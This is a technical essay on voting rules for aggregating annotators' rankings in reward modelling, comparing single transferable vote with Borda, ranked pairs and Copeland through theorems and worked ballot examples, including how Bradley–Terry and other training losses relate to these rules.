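The weights' accuracy depends on the similarity measure used to compute them. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close in an embedding even though annotators would rank them far apart. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of deciding when two responses count as close. STV needs no such measure, because the annotators' rankings determine where the votes go, but it needs several people to rank the same set of responses, while the weighted loss works with ordinary pairs.

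The two approaches also define a copy differently. The guarantee for the weighted loss assumes that people value similar responses almost equally, so about half of them should prefer the copy to the original. A copy that all 55 annotators rank just below the original is a clone by Tideman's definition but would not satisfy that assumption.

### Misreporting a ranking

Annotators who want to influence a model may have reason to submit a ranking they don't believe in. Borda scoring elects D, but the 12 annotators who rank B first have E second and D third, so they prefer E to the winner. If they all move D to last place, D loses 24 points and E wins with 134 points to D's 112. E would also win if only two of them did this.

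The same trick has no effect on STV, which still elects C. STV uses the preferences below E on a ballot only after E has won or been eliminated, so rearranging them can't help E.

Other ways of manipulating STV do work. The 18 annotators who rank A first get C under STV, their fourth choice out of five. If four of them put D above A, C goes out before D, and D wins by 29 to 26, which all 18 prefer. If only three of them switch, C and D tie for last place with 12 votes each, and the Irish tie-breaking rule removes C because it had fewer first preferences. D then goes out with 14 votes to A's 15, and B wins, which all 18 rank last. Manipulating STV on these ballots therefore takes good information about how everyone else has voted, whereas moving D down under Borda works for any number of the B-first annotators from two to 12.

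Annotators can manipulate pairwise rules as well. If the 18 annotators who rank A first move E to last place, E loses its majorities over B and C, and the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs resolves the cycle by dropping E's 28–27 win over D, the narrowest result, and elects D, which those annotators prefer to E.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every rule in this comparison can be manipulated. If a rule picks a winner from rankings without using chance, and at least three responses can win, then some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, unless one voter always decides the result. Freeman and colleagues mention that STV interests researchers partly because finding a successful manipulation can be computationally hard. That difficulty offers little protection here, since five responses can be ranked in only 120 ways and a computer that has the other ballots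 can try them all.

Getting the other ballots is harder. An annotator who works alone usually doesn't see them and may not care which response wins. The risk of manipulation is greater if a developer invites organised groups to shape a model's behaviour, since their members can coordinate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for systems that learn from many people's preferences.

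### When a higher ranking makes a response lose

STV can also go wrong when everyone is honest. Suppose 17 annotators rank three responses:

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |

C goes out first with five votes, all five move to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two annotators in the last row change their ballots to A, B, C, then A has eight first preferences, C five and B four. B now goes out first, its four ballots move to C, and A loses to C by 9 to 8 because two annotators ranked A higher.

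This is a failure of monotonicity, the principle that moving a winner up on some ballots should never make it lose. *The Australian Vote* (2025) explains the mechanism for three candidates. The winner's extra votes have to come from supporters of the candidate it beat in the final round. Without those votes, that candidate can be eliminated earlier, and the original winner then faces a stronger opponent. In this example, A can beat B but not C, and it ends up facing C because it took two votes from B.

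Conversely, if two annotators move A down from first to second on the changed ballots, A wins instead of C. Borda scoring and ranked pairs elect A on both sets of ballots, and under either rule moving a response up can never make it lose.

In reward modelling, A's rise on those two ballots could reflect a real improvement, such as a corrected factual error that two annotators noticed. Before the correction the label favours A over C, and afterwards it favours C over A. Training a reward model on both labels would tend to lower its reward for the corrected text, and training a language model against that reward model would then tend to preserve the error. One case among thousands of prompts would have little effect, but if such cases were common, the noise they added would work against the purpose of the training.

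Defenders of STV can reply that each count concerns one set of ballots, and nobody holds the other election. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) answers that if a winner loses by gaining support, at least one of the two results must be wrong. In the 17-ballot example it isn't obvious which, because the majorities form a cycle and nine annotators prefer C to A both before and after the change. The defence is weaker for reward modelling than for elections, because a developer may well collect rankings of a response and later of a revised version, and the network has to fit a single set of scores to both.

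*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) takes the more tolerant view that the importance of monotonicity depends on how much a society values core support and freedom of association. Freedom of association matters to voters who organise behind a candidate, but it has no obvious counterpart when annotators rank texts. Core support might still matter to a developer who wants responses that some people strongly prefer. That developer would have to accept that correcting a response can occasionally make it lose when it would otherwise have won.

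## What each rule needs to know: theorems on pairwise and partial rankings

All the counts so far started from complete rankings, but most preference data consist of separate choices between two responses. Borda scoring and pairwise majority still work on such data, but STV does not, however many comparisons a developer collects.

### What pairs are enough for

A response's Borda score is the number of times an annotator ranks it above a rival, so we can add it up one rival at a time. On the 55 ballots counted earlier, 37 annotators rank E above A, 36 rank it above C, 33 above B and 28 above D, so E's Borda score is 134. A different group of annotators could have supplied each of these counts, as long as each group was a fair sample of the whole. Ranked pairs also needs only pairwise counts.

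Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, study what this kind of partial information can reveal in general. In their model, a large population of annotators has rankings of m responses. An algorithm can query any set of up to t responses and receives the exact share of the population that holds each possible ranking of that set. It can make unlimited queries, choose each one based on earlier answers, and use randomness. Real data come from a sample and are less exact, so anything impossible in the model is also impossible in practice.

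With t = 2 the algorithm learns the exact split on any pair, which is enough to compute Borda scores. In the worst case it has to query every pair, which takes 28 queries for eight responses. Checking for a Condorcet winner takes only 11. The algorithm runs a knockout tournament of seven matches, then compares the survivor with the four responses it has not yet been compared with. If the survivor loses any of these comparisons, there is no Condorcet winner.

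### Same pairs, different winners

Here are two profiles, each with eight annotators and three responses:

| Annotators | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 3 | C, B, A | C, A, B |
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

In the first profile, A has four first places, C has three and B has one. B is eliminated, its ballot moves to A, and A wins 5 to 3. The second profile is the first with A and B swapped, so B wins 5 to 3. But both profiles have the same pairwise table, in which A and B tie 4 to 4 and each beats C 5 to 3. Borda scoring also gives A and B nine points each in both profiles.

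Both profiles contain one ballot ranking A, B, C and one ranking B, A, C. In the first profile, the other six ballots are three copies of A, B, C and three of its reverse, C, B, A. In the second, they are three copies of B, A, C and three of its reverse, C, A, B. A ranking and its reverse cancel out in every pairwise comparison, so each set of six splits 3 to 3 on every pair, but they don't cancel out in the first-place counts that STV starts from.

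Someone with only the pairwise table could still rule out C and guess between A and B. With as few as five annotators, even that much can be impossible. Suppose three of them submit the rankings A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A. The other two submit one of these pairs:

| Other two ballots | First places (A, B, C) | First to go out | STV winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 1, 2, 2 | A | C |
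| A, B, C and C, B, A | 2, 1, 2 | B | A |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 2, 2, 1 | C | B |

In all three cases A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 3 to 2. The pairwise table is identical, but any of the three responses may win.

### The theorem on STV

Halpern and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of responses, and for queries much larger than pairs. If t is less than m, no algorithm can guarantee a better than 1/m chance of naming an STV winner, which is the chance it would have by picking a response at random. With five responses, even the exact share of the population holding each ranking of every set of four would not be enough to guarantee better than a one-in-five chance.

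The proof builds m profiles that give identical answers to every query but have different winners. The first step is to create a difference in first places that does not show up in the rankings of any smaller set of responses. The construction places A and B next to each other in every ranking, and each of the other responses above or below them at random. A goes ahead of B if the number of responses above the pair is even, and behind B if it is odd. A is therefore first when no responses are above the pair, while B is never first.

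A query that leaves out one of the other responses cannot detect this. The missing response is equally likely to have been above or below, and its position determines whether the number is odd or even, so A and B appear in either order equally often. A query that leaves out A or B cannot show their order. Exchanging A and B throughout would therefore leave every answer the same. With three responses, the recipe produces A, B, C and C, B, A in equal numbers, which is the cancelling pair from the eight-annotator example.

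The next step uses a tiny hidden difference in first places to change the winner. It arranges the responses in a circle and adds a large number of background ballots, with equally many for each ranking whose last response comes immediately after its first on the circle. These ballots give every response the same number of first places, so the hidden difference decides which is eliminated first. The ballots that ranked it first then transfer evenly to the remaining responses, except the next one on the circle, which they rank last. That response now has the fewest votes and is eliminated too, and the eliminations continue around the circle until one response remains. In the five-annotator example, the three shared ballots are the background.

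There is one such profile for each possible winner. An algorithm receives the same answers on all m profiles, so its probability of choosing a given response is the same on each of them. These probabilities add up to one across the m responses, so at least one response has a probability of 1/m or less. On the profile where that response wins, the algorithm chooses the winner with probability at most 1/m.

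Plurality fails for the same reason. Queries about three responses out of four are enough to compute scores under a rule that gives three points for first place and one for second, but not to count first places alone.

STV can therefore recount a dataset that holds each annotator's full ranking of the same responses, but not one of separate pairwise choices. Rankings that have been split into pairs can still be rebuilt if the file shows, for example, that one person preferred A to B, B to C and A to C on the same prompt. Once the annotator identifiers are removed, the rankings can no longer be recovered. Keeping the identifiers or the original rankings takes almost no extra effort or storage.

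### Estimating the STV winner from a model

The theorem concerns the worst case, and some pairwise tables do determine the STV winner. If 90 percent of annotators prefer A to B and 90 percent prefer A to C, at most 20 percent can rank B or C above A. At least 80 percent therefore rank A first, so A wins under STV.

For closer contests, a developer could fit a model of preferences to the pairs, generate full rankings from it and count those. The obvious candidate is the Bradley–Terry model, extended to treat a ranking as a series of choices, but with enough simulated annotators, STV, Borda scoring and pairwise majority all give the same ranking under this model. It uses one set of rewards for all annotators, and the response with the lowest reward always has the smallest expected share of first places among those remaining, so STV eliminates the responses from lowest reward to highest.

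A more useful model lets annotators have different preferences. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding, with weights that vary from person to person. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to identify the average weights, and so the response with the highest average utility.

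One comparison per person reveals much less about how people differ. Suppose half the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly. They then split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses. A population divided in the same way over formality also splits 50 to 50 on every pair, so these comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. Two comparisons from the same person show which preferences go together, and Ge and colleagues prove that two per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights. A single comparison can also be enough if it records whether the preference is strong.

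Once the distribution is known, a developer could in principle use it to work out how often each ranking of any set of responses occurs, and so calculate the STV winner. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because under the linear model, comparisons between other responses can supply the missing information. The requirements are demanding, since the embedding has to capture everything annotators care about and the developer has to produce pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Ge and colleagues do not calculate STV winners, and estimating the whole distribution takes more annotators than estimating the average.

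### Asking only as far as the count requires

STV needs few answers if annotators can be asked again later. Each annotator first names a favourite. When a response is eliminated, only its current supporters name their next choice among those remaining. On the 55 ballots, the single-seat count would take 55 answers at the start, six after E is eliminated, nine after D and 16 after B. That makes 86 answers, compared with 275 entries on the full ballots.

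The saving grows with the number of responses. The lowest of k responses has at most 1/k of the votes, so with 100 responses the average annotator answers fewer than five questions, even in the worst case. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For n annotators and m responses, the total is on the order of n(log m)² bits. Borda scoring and ranked pairs need on the order of nm log m bits, the same order as collecting every annotator's full ranking.

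Under Borda, each annotator can read only two responses, but every pair must be judged by someone. Under STV, each annotator gives only a few answers but must read all the responses to name a favourite. This difference in what annotators must read is why the result here seems to reverse the earlier one, in which Borda was easy and STV impossible.

In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) let an algorithm ask annotators for their next-best response until the winner is certain. They compare the number of questions it asks with the fewest that would have been enough in hindsight. For plurality, the ratio is at most two. For Borda, a well-chosen method keeps the ratio from growing faster than the square root of the number of responses. For any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of responses.

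*Computing Voting Rules with Improvement Feedback* (Micha and Varsamis, 2025) considers annotators who see one response and offer a slightly better one. Annotators leave their own favourite unchanged, so this feedback can be used to count each response's first places, which determine the plurality winner and the response STV eliminates first. In the worst case, though, it cannot identify the Borda or Condorcet winner, while pairwise comparisons can identify both.

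Going back to annotators is awkward when they work at different times. With four or five responses to rank, a developer would probably find it simpler to collect the whole ranking at once.

### When annotators rank only their favourites

Another way to save effort is to collect only the top few places, but each rule then needs a convention for unranked responses. Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, stop counting an STV ballot once all the responses it ranks have been eliminated. For Borda, the unranked responses share the remaining points equally. In pairwise comparisons, a ranked response beats an unranked one, and two unranked responses are not compared.

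Applying these conventions to the 55 ballots gives the following winners:

| Places collected | Single-seat STV | Borda | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | B | none |
| 3 | C | E | E |
| 4 or 5 | C | D | E |

STV elects C once annotators rank at least two places, although with only two, 16 of the 55 ballots have dropped out by the final round and C wins by just 21 to 18. The Borda winner is different at every ballot length. D leads E by two Borda points when annotators rank four places, but trails by three points when they rank only three.

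But the STV winner can depend on ballot length, the number of candidates each voter may rank. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022) prove in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* that with k candidates, up to k − 1 can win at different ballot lengths, even if voters' preferences stay the same. Nine ballots are enough to produce two winners at different lengths with three candidates, and 24 are enough to produce three winners with four. They also shortened the ballots from 168 real elections and found that the winner changed with ballot length in a quarter of them, though only one election had three different winners.

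STV also has no general advantage over the other rules on short ballots. Ayadi and colleagues simulated elections with seven candidates and 100 voters whose rankings were scattered around a common order. With moderate scatter, ballots listing only the top two candidates produced the same winner as full rankings about 95 or 96 percent of the time under STV, Borda and ranked pairs. With much more scatter, the figures were 74 percent for STV, 77 for Borda and 73 for ranked pairs. With completely random rankings, all three fell below 60 percent. Short ballots therefore work best when annotators largely agree, and the choice of rule also matters least in that case.

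When some annotators have not finished, the developer may want to know whether a response can still win. *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes* (Han, Marian and Xia, 2023) shows that answering this for STV with truncated ballots is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. The paper also gives a method that is fast when either the number of candidates or the number of missing votes is small, and in annotation both usually are.

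### How many responses one person can rank

Since STV needs the same person to consider every response, each prompt should have only as many responses as one person can judge carefully. In the worst case, ranking nine responses takes at least 19 pairwise comparisons, while ranking five takes seven. Halpern and colleagues cite experiments in which raising the number of candidates from three to six led voters to put less effort into learning the candidates' positions and to rely on arbitrary rules of thumb. Candidates' policies are different from chatbot answers, but annotators also have to read everything they rank, and the lower places on a long ballot may well reflect more noise than preference.

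Smaller sets of responses are easier to rank carefully, but they leave the rule fewer to choose between, and STV can make a difference only when there are at least three.

### Ties in small panels

Small panels cause a further problem for STV, because so much depends on which response has the fewest votes. In the earlier case of five annotators whose first preferences split two, one, one and one, a lot decides which of three responses goes out. These ballots show how much can depend on the draw:

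| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
| 1 | C | D | B | A |
| 1 | D | B | C | A |

If B goes out first, C wins. If C goes out first, D wins, and if D goes out first, B wins. The draw gives each of them a one-in-three chance, and A, which started with the most votes, cannot win. Borda elects B with ten points, against eight for C and six each for A and D. B is also the Condorcet winner. A developer who used a single STV count would be training the reward model on a randomly chosen winner for this prompt, even though Borda and pairwise aggregation both choose B.

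Finding every response that could win under some way of breaking ties is NP-complete in general. With four responses there are only 24 elimination orders, so a computer can follow them all and report when the winner depends on tie-breaking.

The number of annotators affects whether STV may have to break a tie by lot. With five annotators and three responses it never does, because either one response has a majority of first choices or they split 2-2-1 and the response with one is eliminated. With seven annotators, first choices can split 3-2-2, which leaves two responses tied for last. This would happen on 29 percent of prompts if first choices were random. Real first choices rarely are, so these ties should be less common when one response is clearly better. An odd number of annotators also rules out ties between any two responses, which helps the pairwise rules and the final round of STV.

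Under single transferable vote, one ballot can change the winner even when ties are not broken by lot. In an example from de Panafieu and colleagues, six annotators rank three responses. Two rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, one ranks them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. Each response has two first places. If ties favour the earlier letter, C is eliminated first and A wins. If one annotator changes from B, C, A to C, A, B, B is eliminated first and C wins by four votes to two. Borda scoring and pairwise majority elect C both before and after the change.

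## Turning a count into a training signal

### The voting rule inside the standard loss

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the responses to a prompt by Borda score if annotators compare every pair equally often and the network can give each response any reward.

The proof is short. Write p(A, B) for the share of annotators who prefer A to B. The loss for one prompt is

loss = −Σ p(A, B) × log P(A preferred to B),

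where the sum covers every ordered pair of responses. At the minimum, a tiny change in A's reward leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating with respect to that reward gives the condition

sum over rivals B of P(A preferred to B) = sum over rivals B of p(A, B).

The right-hand side is A's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The left-hand side is the number of rivals A should beat on an average ballot, according to the fitted rewards. Adding one half to the left-hand side, for an imaginary tie between A and itself, makes it the same function of reward for every response, and this function increases with reward. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

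Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to the mathematician Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry did. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a preference but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator was, and proved that training averages over it by Borda count.

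On the 55 ballots, with A's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for D, 0.95 for E, 0.54 for C and 0.45 for B. D ranks just ahead of E, although E beats D head to head, and C, the STV winner, ranks third.

The theorem assumes that the rewards that minimise the loss are finite. If every annotator ranks A first, the loss keeps falling as A's reward rises. A small penalty on the square of each reward keeps the rewards finite without changing their order.

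### When the match with Borda breaks down

Real data rarely cover all pairs equally. D gets 109 of its Borda points against A, B and C, while E gets 106. E beats D 28 to 27 in their direct comparison. If the D–E pair appears more than three times as often in the data as each other pair, E's one-vote lead outweighs D's three-point lead and E gets the higher reward. A developer who sensibly collects extra judgments on close pairs could therefore change the winner unintentionally.

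Limits on the reward function can do more damage. A common simplification makes the reward a weighted sum of the numbers in a response's embedding. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that Bradley–Terry training of such a linear reward can violate two basic requirements, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality requires that A get a higher reward than B if every annotator prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires that, if some linear reward orders every pair as the majority does, training find that order. The proof covers a broad class of convex losses. It assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that each annotator's rankings fit a linear reward, so neither uneven sampling nor erratic annotators can explain the failure.

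*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example in which training overrules a unanimous preference. The numbers here have been added for illustration. Three responses have two features each: A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.1, 0.1). The only annotator gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, which makes A worth 0.5, C worth 0.05 and B worth 0. If the squares of the reward's two weights must add up to one, the choice of weights mainly affects the loss on comparisons with A, because A is far from the other two responses. The loss on B and C barely changes, because they are close together. The best weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which give C a reward of −0.09, below B's zero. This reverses the annotator's preference for C over B, because those two responses differ only slightly and in a different direction from the other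 pairs.

With several annotators, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary because disagreement has the same effect. A large reward gap in a disputed direction increases the loss on comparisons from annotators who disagree with it. Hollender and Kraiczy show that both failures can persist for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also show that Pareto optimality holds for linear rewards in an idealized setting where comparisons are spread evenly over all directions, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail there. Full-size reward models are much more flexible and adjust their embeddings during training, so these theorems identify a risk but don't establish how often it occurs.

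The same limits apply to labels from an STV count. If B's features are exactly midway between those of A and C, every linear reward places B between them or ties all three, so the network cannot learn that B won. Ge and colleagues address such limits with a rule that fills a ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the response with the most pairwise majority wins among those that a linear reward could put there without overriding a unanimous preference. A developer could restrict an STV ranking in a similar way, but it is unclear how many of STV's properties the restricted ranking would keep.

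### One majority label per pair

When several people judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. If each pair has one majority label, the right-hand side of the condition above becomes the number of rivals that A beats by pairwise majority. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by that number. On the 55 ballots, the order becomes E, D, C, B, A, with the Condorcet winner first. E's 28–27 win over D now counts as much as D's 43–12 win over C.

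Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical faults. If only one person judges each pair, that person's label is also the majority label, so ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule. Any response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward.

However, the recorded comparisons may not match what most annotators think. Suppose a different annotator, chosen at random from the 55, judged each pair. E would win all four of its comparisons 13.5 percent of the time, and D would win all four of its comparisons 13.6 percent of the time. A response's expected number of wins is its Borda score divided by the number of annotators. A network trained on many similar prompts with one label per pair would therefore tend to reproduce the Borda ranking.

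### Labels from an STV count

A developer can compute majority labels one pair at a time, but STV needs all the full rankings for a prompt at once. It produces a winner, an elimination order or a set of elected responses, and the developer has to turn one of these into labels. The table shows four ways to do this with the 55 ballots.

| Method | Labels | Labels that agree with the pairwise majority |
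|---|---|---|
| Winner against the rest | C over A, B, D and E | 2 of 4 |
| Elimination order, reversed | every pair in C, A, B, D, E | 2 of 10 |
| Repeated counts | every pair in C, B, E, D, A | 6 of 10 |
| Elected against unelected, three seats | A, B and D over C and E | 1 of 6 |

Labelling the winner as better than every other response uses only the choice of winner, which STV is designed to produce and near-copies cannot change. These labels don't compare the losing responses with each other, so the network would learn nothing from this prompt about whether D is better than A, though 37 of the 55 annotators think it is. If the sample contains a near-copy of C, one label also trains the network to score C above a text almost identical to it.

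The reversed elimination order supplies a label for every pair, but many of these labels may reflect little of the annotators' preferences. If five annotators all submit the ranking A, B, C, D, then A has five first preferences, and B, C and D tie for last place with none. STV elects A but has no basis for ordering the other three, even though every annotator ranked them B, C, D.

Ties are common in STV when rankings are similar. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, simulated 100 voters ranking ten candidates. When the average voter disagreed with a common order on at most 15 percent of pairs, more than half of the STV rounds had ties, and random tie-breaking decided large parts of the ranking. They also compared the results with the Kemeny ranking, which disagrees with the fewest pairwise choices on the ballots. STV's top places often matched it.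 Building the ranking from the top, by repeatedly choosing a winner and removing it, matched the bottom places better.

Boehmer and colleagues used plurality to choose each winner, but a developer could run a complete STV count each time. On the five identical ballots, repeated counts give the correct ranking, A, B, C, D. On the 55 ballots, C wins the first count, B the second and E the third, and D then beats A. The resulting ranking, C, B, E, D, A, puts A last, as the pairwise majorities do, whereas the elimination order put A second. Repeated counts also correct the position of the near-copy that every annotator ranks just below C. Once C is removed, the copy holds all of C's votes and wins the second count, so it ranks next to C instead of last. The extra counts take almost no computing time.

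Another option is to score each response by the number of rounds it survives, which gives C 4, A 3, B 2, D 1 and E 0. The network could then learn to predict these scores directly. They contain much less information than Borda scores, though they look similar. A gets one point more than B whether it survived by two votes or by twenty, and adding a response that nobody ranks first raises every other score by one. The scores also have the same problem with ties, because they follow the elimination order.

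Labelling elected responses above unelected ones makes sense only if the developer wants several winners. This labelling doesn't rank the winners against each other, so A's 18 supporters and B's 12 both have a response on the preferred side. But it also puts A above E, even though 37 annotators ranked E above A.

### From many prompts to one reward

STV settles disagreements only within each prompt. Whichever labels the developer chooses, the network must then fit all the prompts at once, which settles disagreements between prompts by something close to Borda. Suppose concise answers win the count on 60 percent of prompts and detailed answers on the rest, and the network cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The fitted rewards then favour concise answers on every prompt by log(60/40), or 0.41 points. With more than two kinds of answer, the condition from the Borda proof applies again,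 with each prompt's STV ranking in place of an annotator's ballot.

Counting votes before training also makes the rewards more extreme. Suppose that 55 percent of annotators prefer the concise answer on every prompt. Training on their individual choices gives that answer a reward lead of 0.20 points. If five randomly chosen annotators vote on each prompt and only the winner goes into the data, the concise answer wins on 59 percent of prompts and its lead rises to 0.38. If everyone voted, it would always win, and only a penalty on large rewards would keep its lead finite.

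These differences grow when developers train the language model against the reward. With τ at 0.2, as in the earlier calculation, a lead of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a concise answer by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.38 multiplies them by about 6.6. Majority labels have the same effect because they are identical to STV labels when there are two responses. A developer could reduce this effect by weighting each label by the winner's share of the final-round vote.

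### Why losses add up and STV does not

Training losses add up over annotators, which is an obstacle to the simpler approach of skipping labels and training on a loss whose minimum gives the STV result. If electing A gives the lowest total loss for each of two groups, it also gives the lowest total for the groups combined. Under STV, however, A can win in each group separately and lose when their ballots are counted together, as two batches of 16 ballots show.

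| Ballot | Batch one | Batch two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 7 | 11 |

In batch one, C is eliminated first and A beats B by 9 to 7. In batch two, B is eliminated first and A beats C by 9 to 7. When the batches are pooled, A has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated first. Its ten ballots move to B, which beats C by 21 to 11. Therefore, no loss that adds up one term per annotator for each possible winner can have the STV winner as its minimum on all three sets of ballots. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) proves the same point with 26 ballots arranged in a similar pattern.

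As *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) recounts, Smith and Young proved in the 1970s that only rules that add up points awarded by position, such as plurality and Borda, meet all of four conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike, and never switch from one winner to another without passing through a tie. Also, if two groups of voters have winners in common, exactly those candidates must win when the groups combine. STV fails this last condition.

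STV also reacts very unevenly to changes in single ballots. Suppose one of the 11 annotators in the pooled data who rank C, A, B submits A, C, B instead. C now has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated first, and A beats B by 21 to 11. The Bradley–Terry rewards hardly change, with A's lead over B rising from 0.44 points to 0.48. Most other changes to a single ballot would not change the STV winner. Gradient descent trains a network by following small changes in the loss, so it can't use a result that stays constant and then jumps.

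A developer can still count the ballots before training despite the jumps, because the network trains on the finished labels without differentiating through the count. But the jumps also mean one careless annotator can reverse several labels at once.

### STV as a statistical estimate

STV can be written as a sum over annotators if the result is a full ranking and the number of annotators is limited. Conitzer and Sandholm assume that there is a correct ranking and that each ballot is an independent, noisy copy of it. They ask which voting rules pick the most probable correct answer under some pattern of noise. Such a rule is called a maximum-likelihood estimator, and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is also maximum-likelihood estimation. Borda is a maximum-likelihood estimator for both the best candidate and the correct ranking, STV is one only for the ranking, and ranked pairs is one for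 neither.

Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, restate the result in terms of scores, which makes the corresponding loss easy to write down. With three responses, an annotator's loss for a proposed ranking has two parts:

- 1 if the annotator's first choice is in last place;
- a small amount ε if, once the last-placed response is gone, the annotator's ballot counts for the response in second-last place.

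The total is lowest when the response with the fewest first preferences comes last and the rest of the order also follows the count. For this to work, ε must be so small that the second part can never outweigh a single vote in the first. With 32 ballots, 1/33 is small enough. The totals for the two batches are then:

| Proposed ranking | Batch one | Batch two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | **4.21** | 7.12 | 11.33 |
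| A, C, B | 7.12 | **4.21** | 11.33 |
| B, A, C | 4.27 | 7.36 | 11.64 |
| B, C, A | 5.12 | 5.21 | **10.33** |
| C, A, B | 7.36 | 4.27 | 11.64 |
| C, B, A | 5.36 | 5.27 | 10.64 |

A wins both batches, but with a different ranking below it in each, and each of those rankings does badly in the other batch. The ranking B, C, A is only third best in each batch but has the lowest total when they are pooled, so the winner changes from A to B. Each ranking's pooled total is still the sum of its totals in the two batches.

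ε has to shrink as the number of annotators grows. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia prove that no fixed set of scores reproduces STV if the number of ballots is unlimited. This hardly matters for a panel of known size. A bigger problem is that the loss depends only on the order of the rewards, so it too stays flat until two responses swap ranks. A developer would have to smooth it before training on it.

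The scores could also provide a better way to break ties than drawing lots. When several responses tie for last place, the rule eliminates the one whose removal would produce the smallest vote total for any remaining response in the next round. In the earlier example of six annotators and a three-way tie, removing A or B leaves a response with two votes, while removing C leaves two responses with three each. The rule therefore keeps C, which then wins, as it does under Borda and pairwise majority. A fully symmetrical tie would still have to be broken by lot.

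The noise model behind STV is an implausible description of how people judge. If the correct ranking is A, B, C, an annotator must be exactly as likely to submit A, C, B as the correct ranking. With ε at 1/33, if putting B first halves a ballot's probability, putting C first and A second must divide it by more than eight billion. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest judging a rule partly by whether its noise model is reasonable, and STV does poorly on that test.

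The Plackett–Luce model is a more natural choice for training on whole rankings. It extends Bradley–Terry, underlies the Starling loss, and makes the probability of each successive choice proportional to exp(reward). Its loss is smooth and adds up over annotators. Fitted to the 32 pooled ballots, it gives A a 52 percent chance of being ranked first, B 32 percent and C 16 percent. A came first on only 31 percent of the ballots, but all the other annotators put it second, and the model uses those second preferences, whereas STV eliminates A before counting any of them.

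A developer can reproduce an STV count by fitting a Plackett–Luce model in stages. The model is first fitted only to first choices, so it ranks the responses by their number of first places. The developer then removes the lowest-ranked response, transfers its ballots to their next choices and fits the model again. Each round has a smooth loss, but that loss cannot include the removals between rounds.

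### Losses for other voting rules

Researchers have designed losses for some other voting rules. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose one for Kemeny's rule and one for Copeland's. The Kemeny loss for a single comparison is

loss = 1 / (1 + exp(gap / s)),

where the gap is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and s controls the smoothing. The loss is near zero when the rewards agree clearly with the annotator and near one when they clearly disagree. With very little smoothing, it simply counts disagreements. The logistic loss keeps growing as the disagreement gets larger, so a few badly mispredicted comparisons can outweigh many others. An and colleagues prove that as the smoothing vanishes, the best rewards approach a Kemeny ranking, or the closest one the network can represent.

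The Copeland loss passes the gap through a steeper curve and adds a penalty on large gaps. It is less closely related to Copeland's rule than its name implies. For a single pair, the loss provably favours the majority's choice, but so does the logistic loss. With several responses, averaging over annotators gives more weight to large majorities, whereas Copeland's rule counts all majorities equally. As the curve becomes a sharp step and the penalty shrinks, minimizing the loss amounts to minimizing disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule again. The majority labels that Xiao and colleagues studied are a more direct way to get Copeland's ranking.

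An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences among five, seven and nine alternatives, some with a consistent order and others with near-ties or cycles, and the results fit the theory. Bradley–Terry often missed the Copeland winner when there were near-ties or cycles. When the data mixed groups with different preferences, it also often missed the Condorcet winner, which the Kemeny loss always chose.

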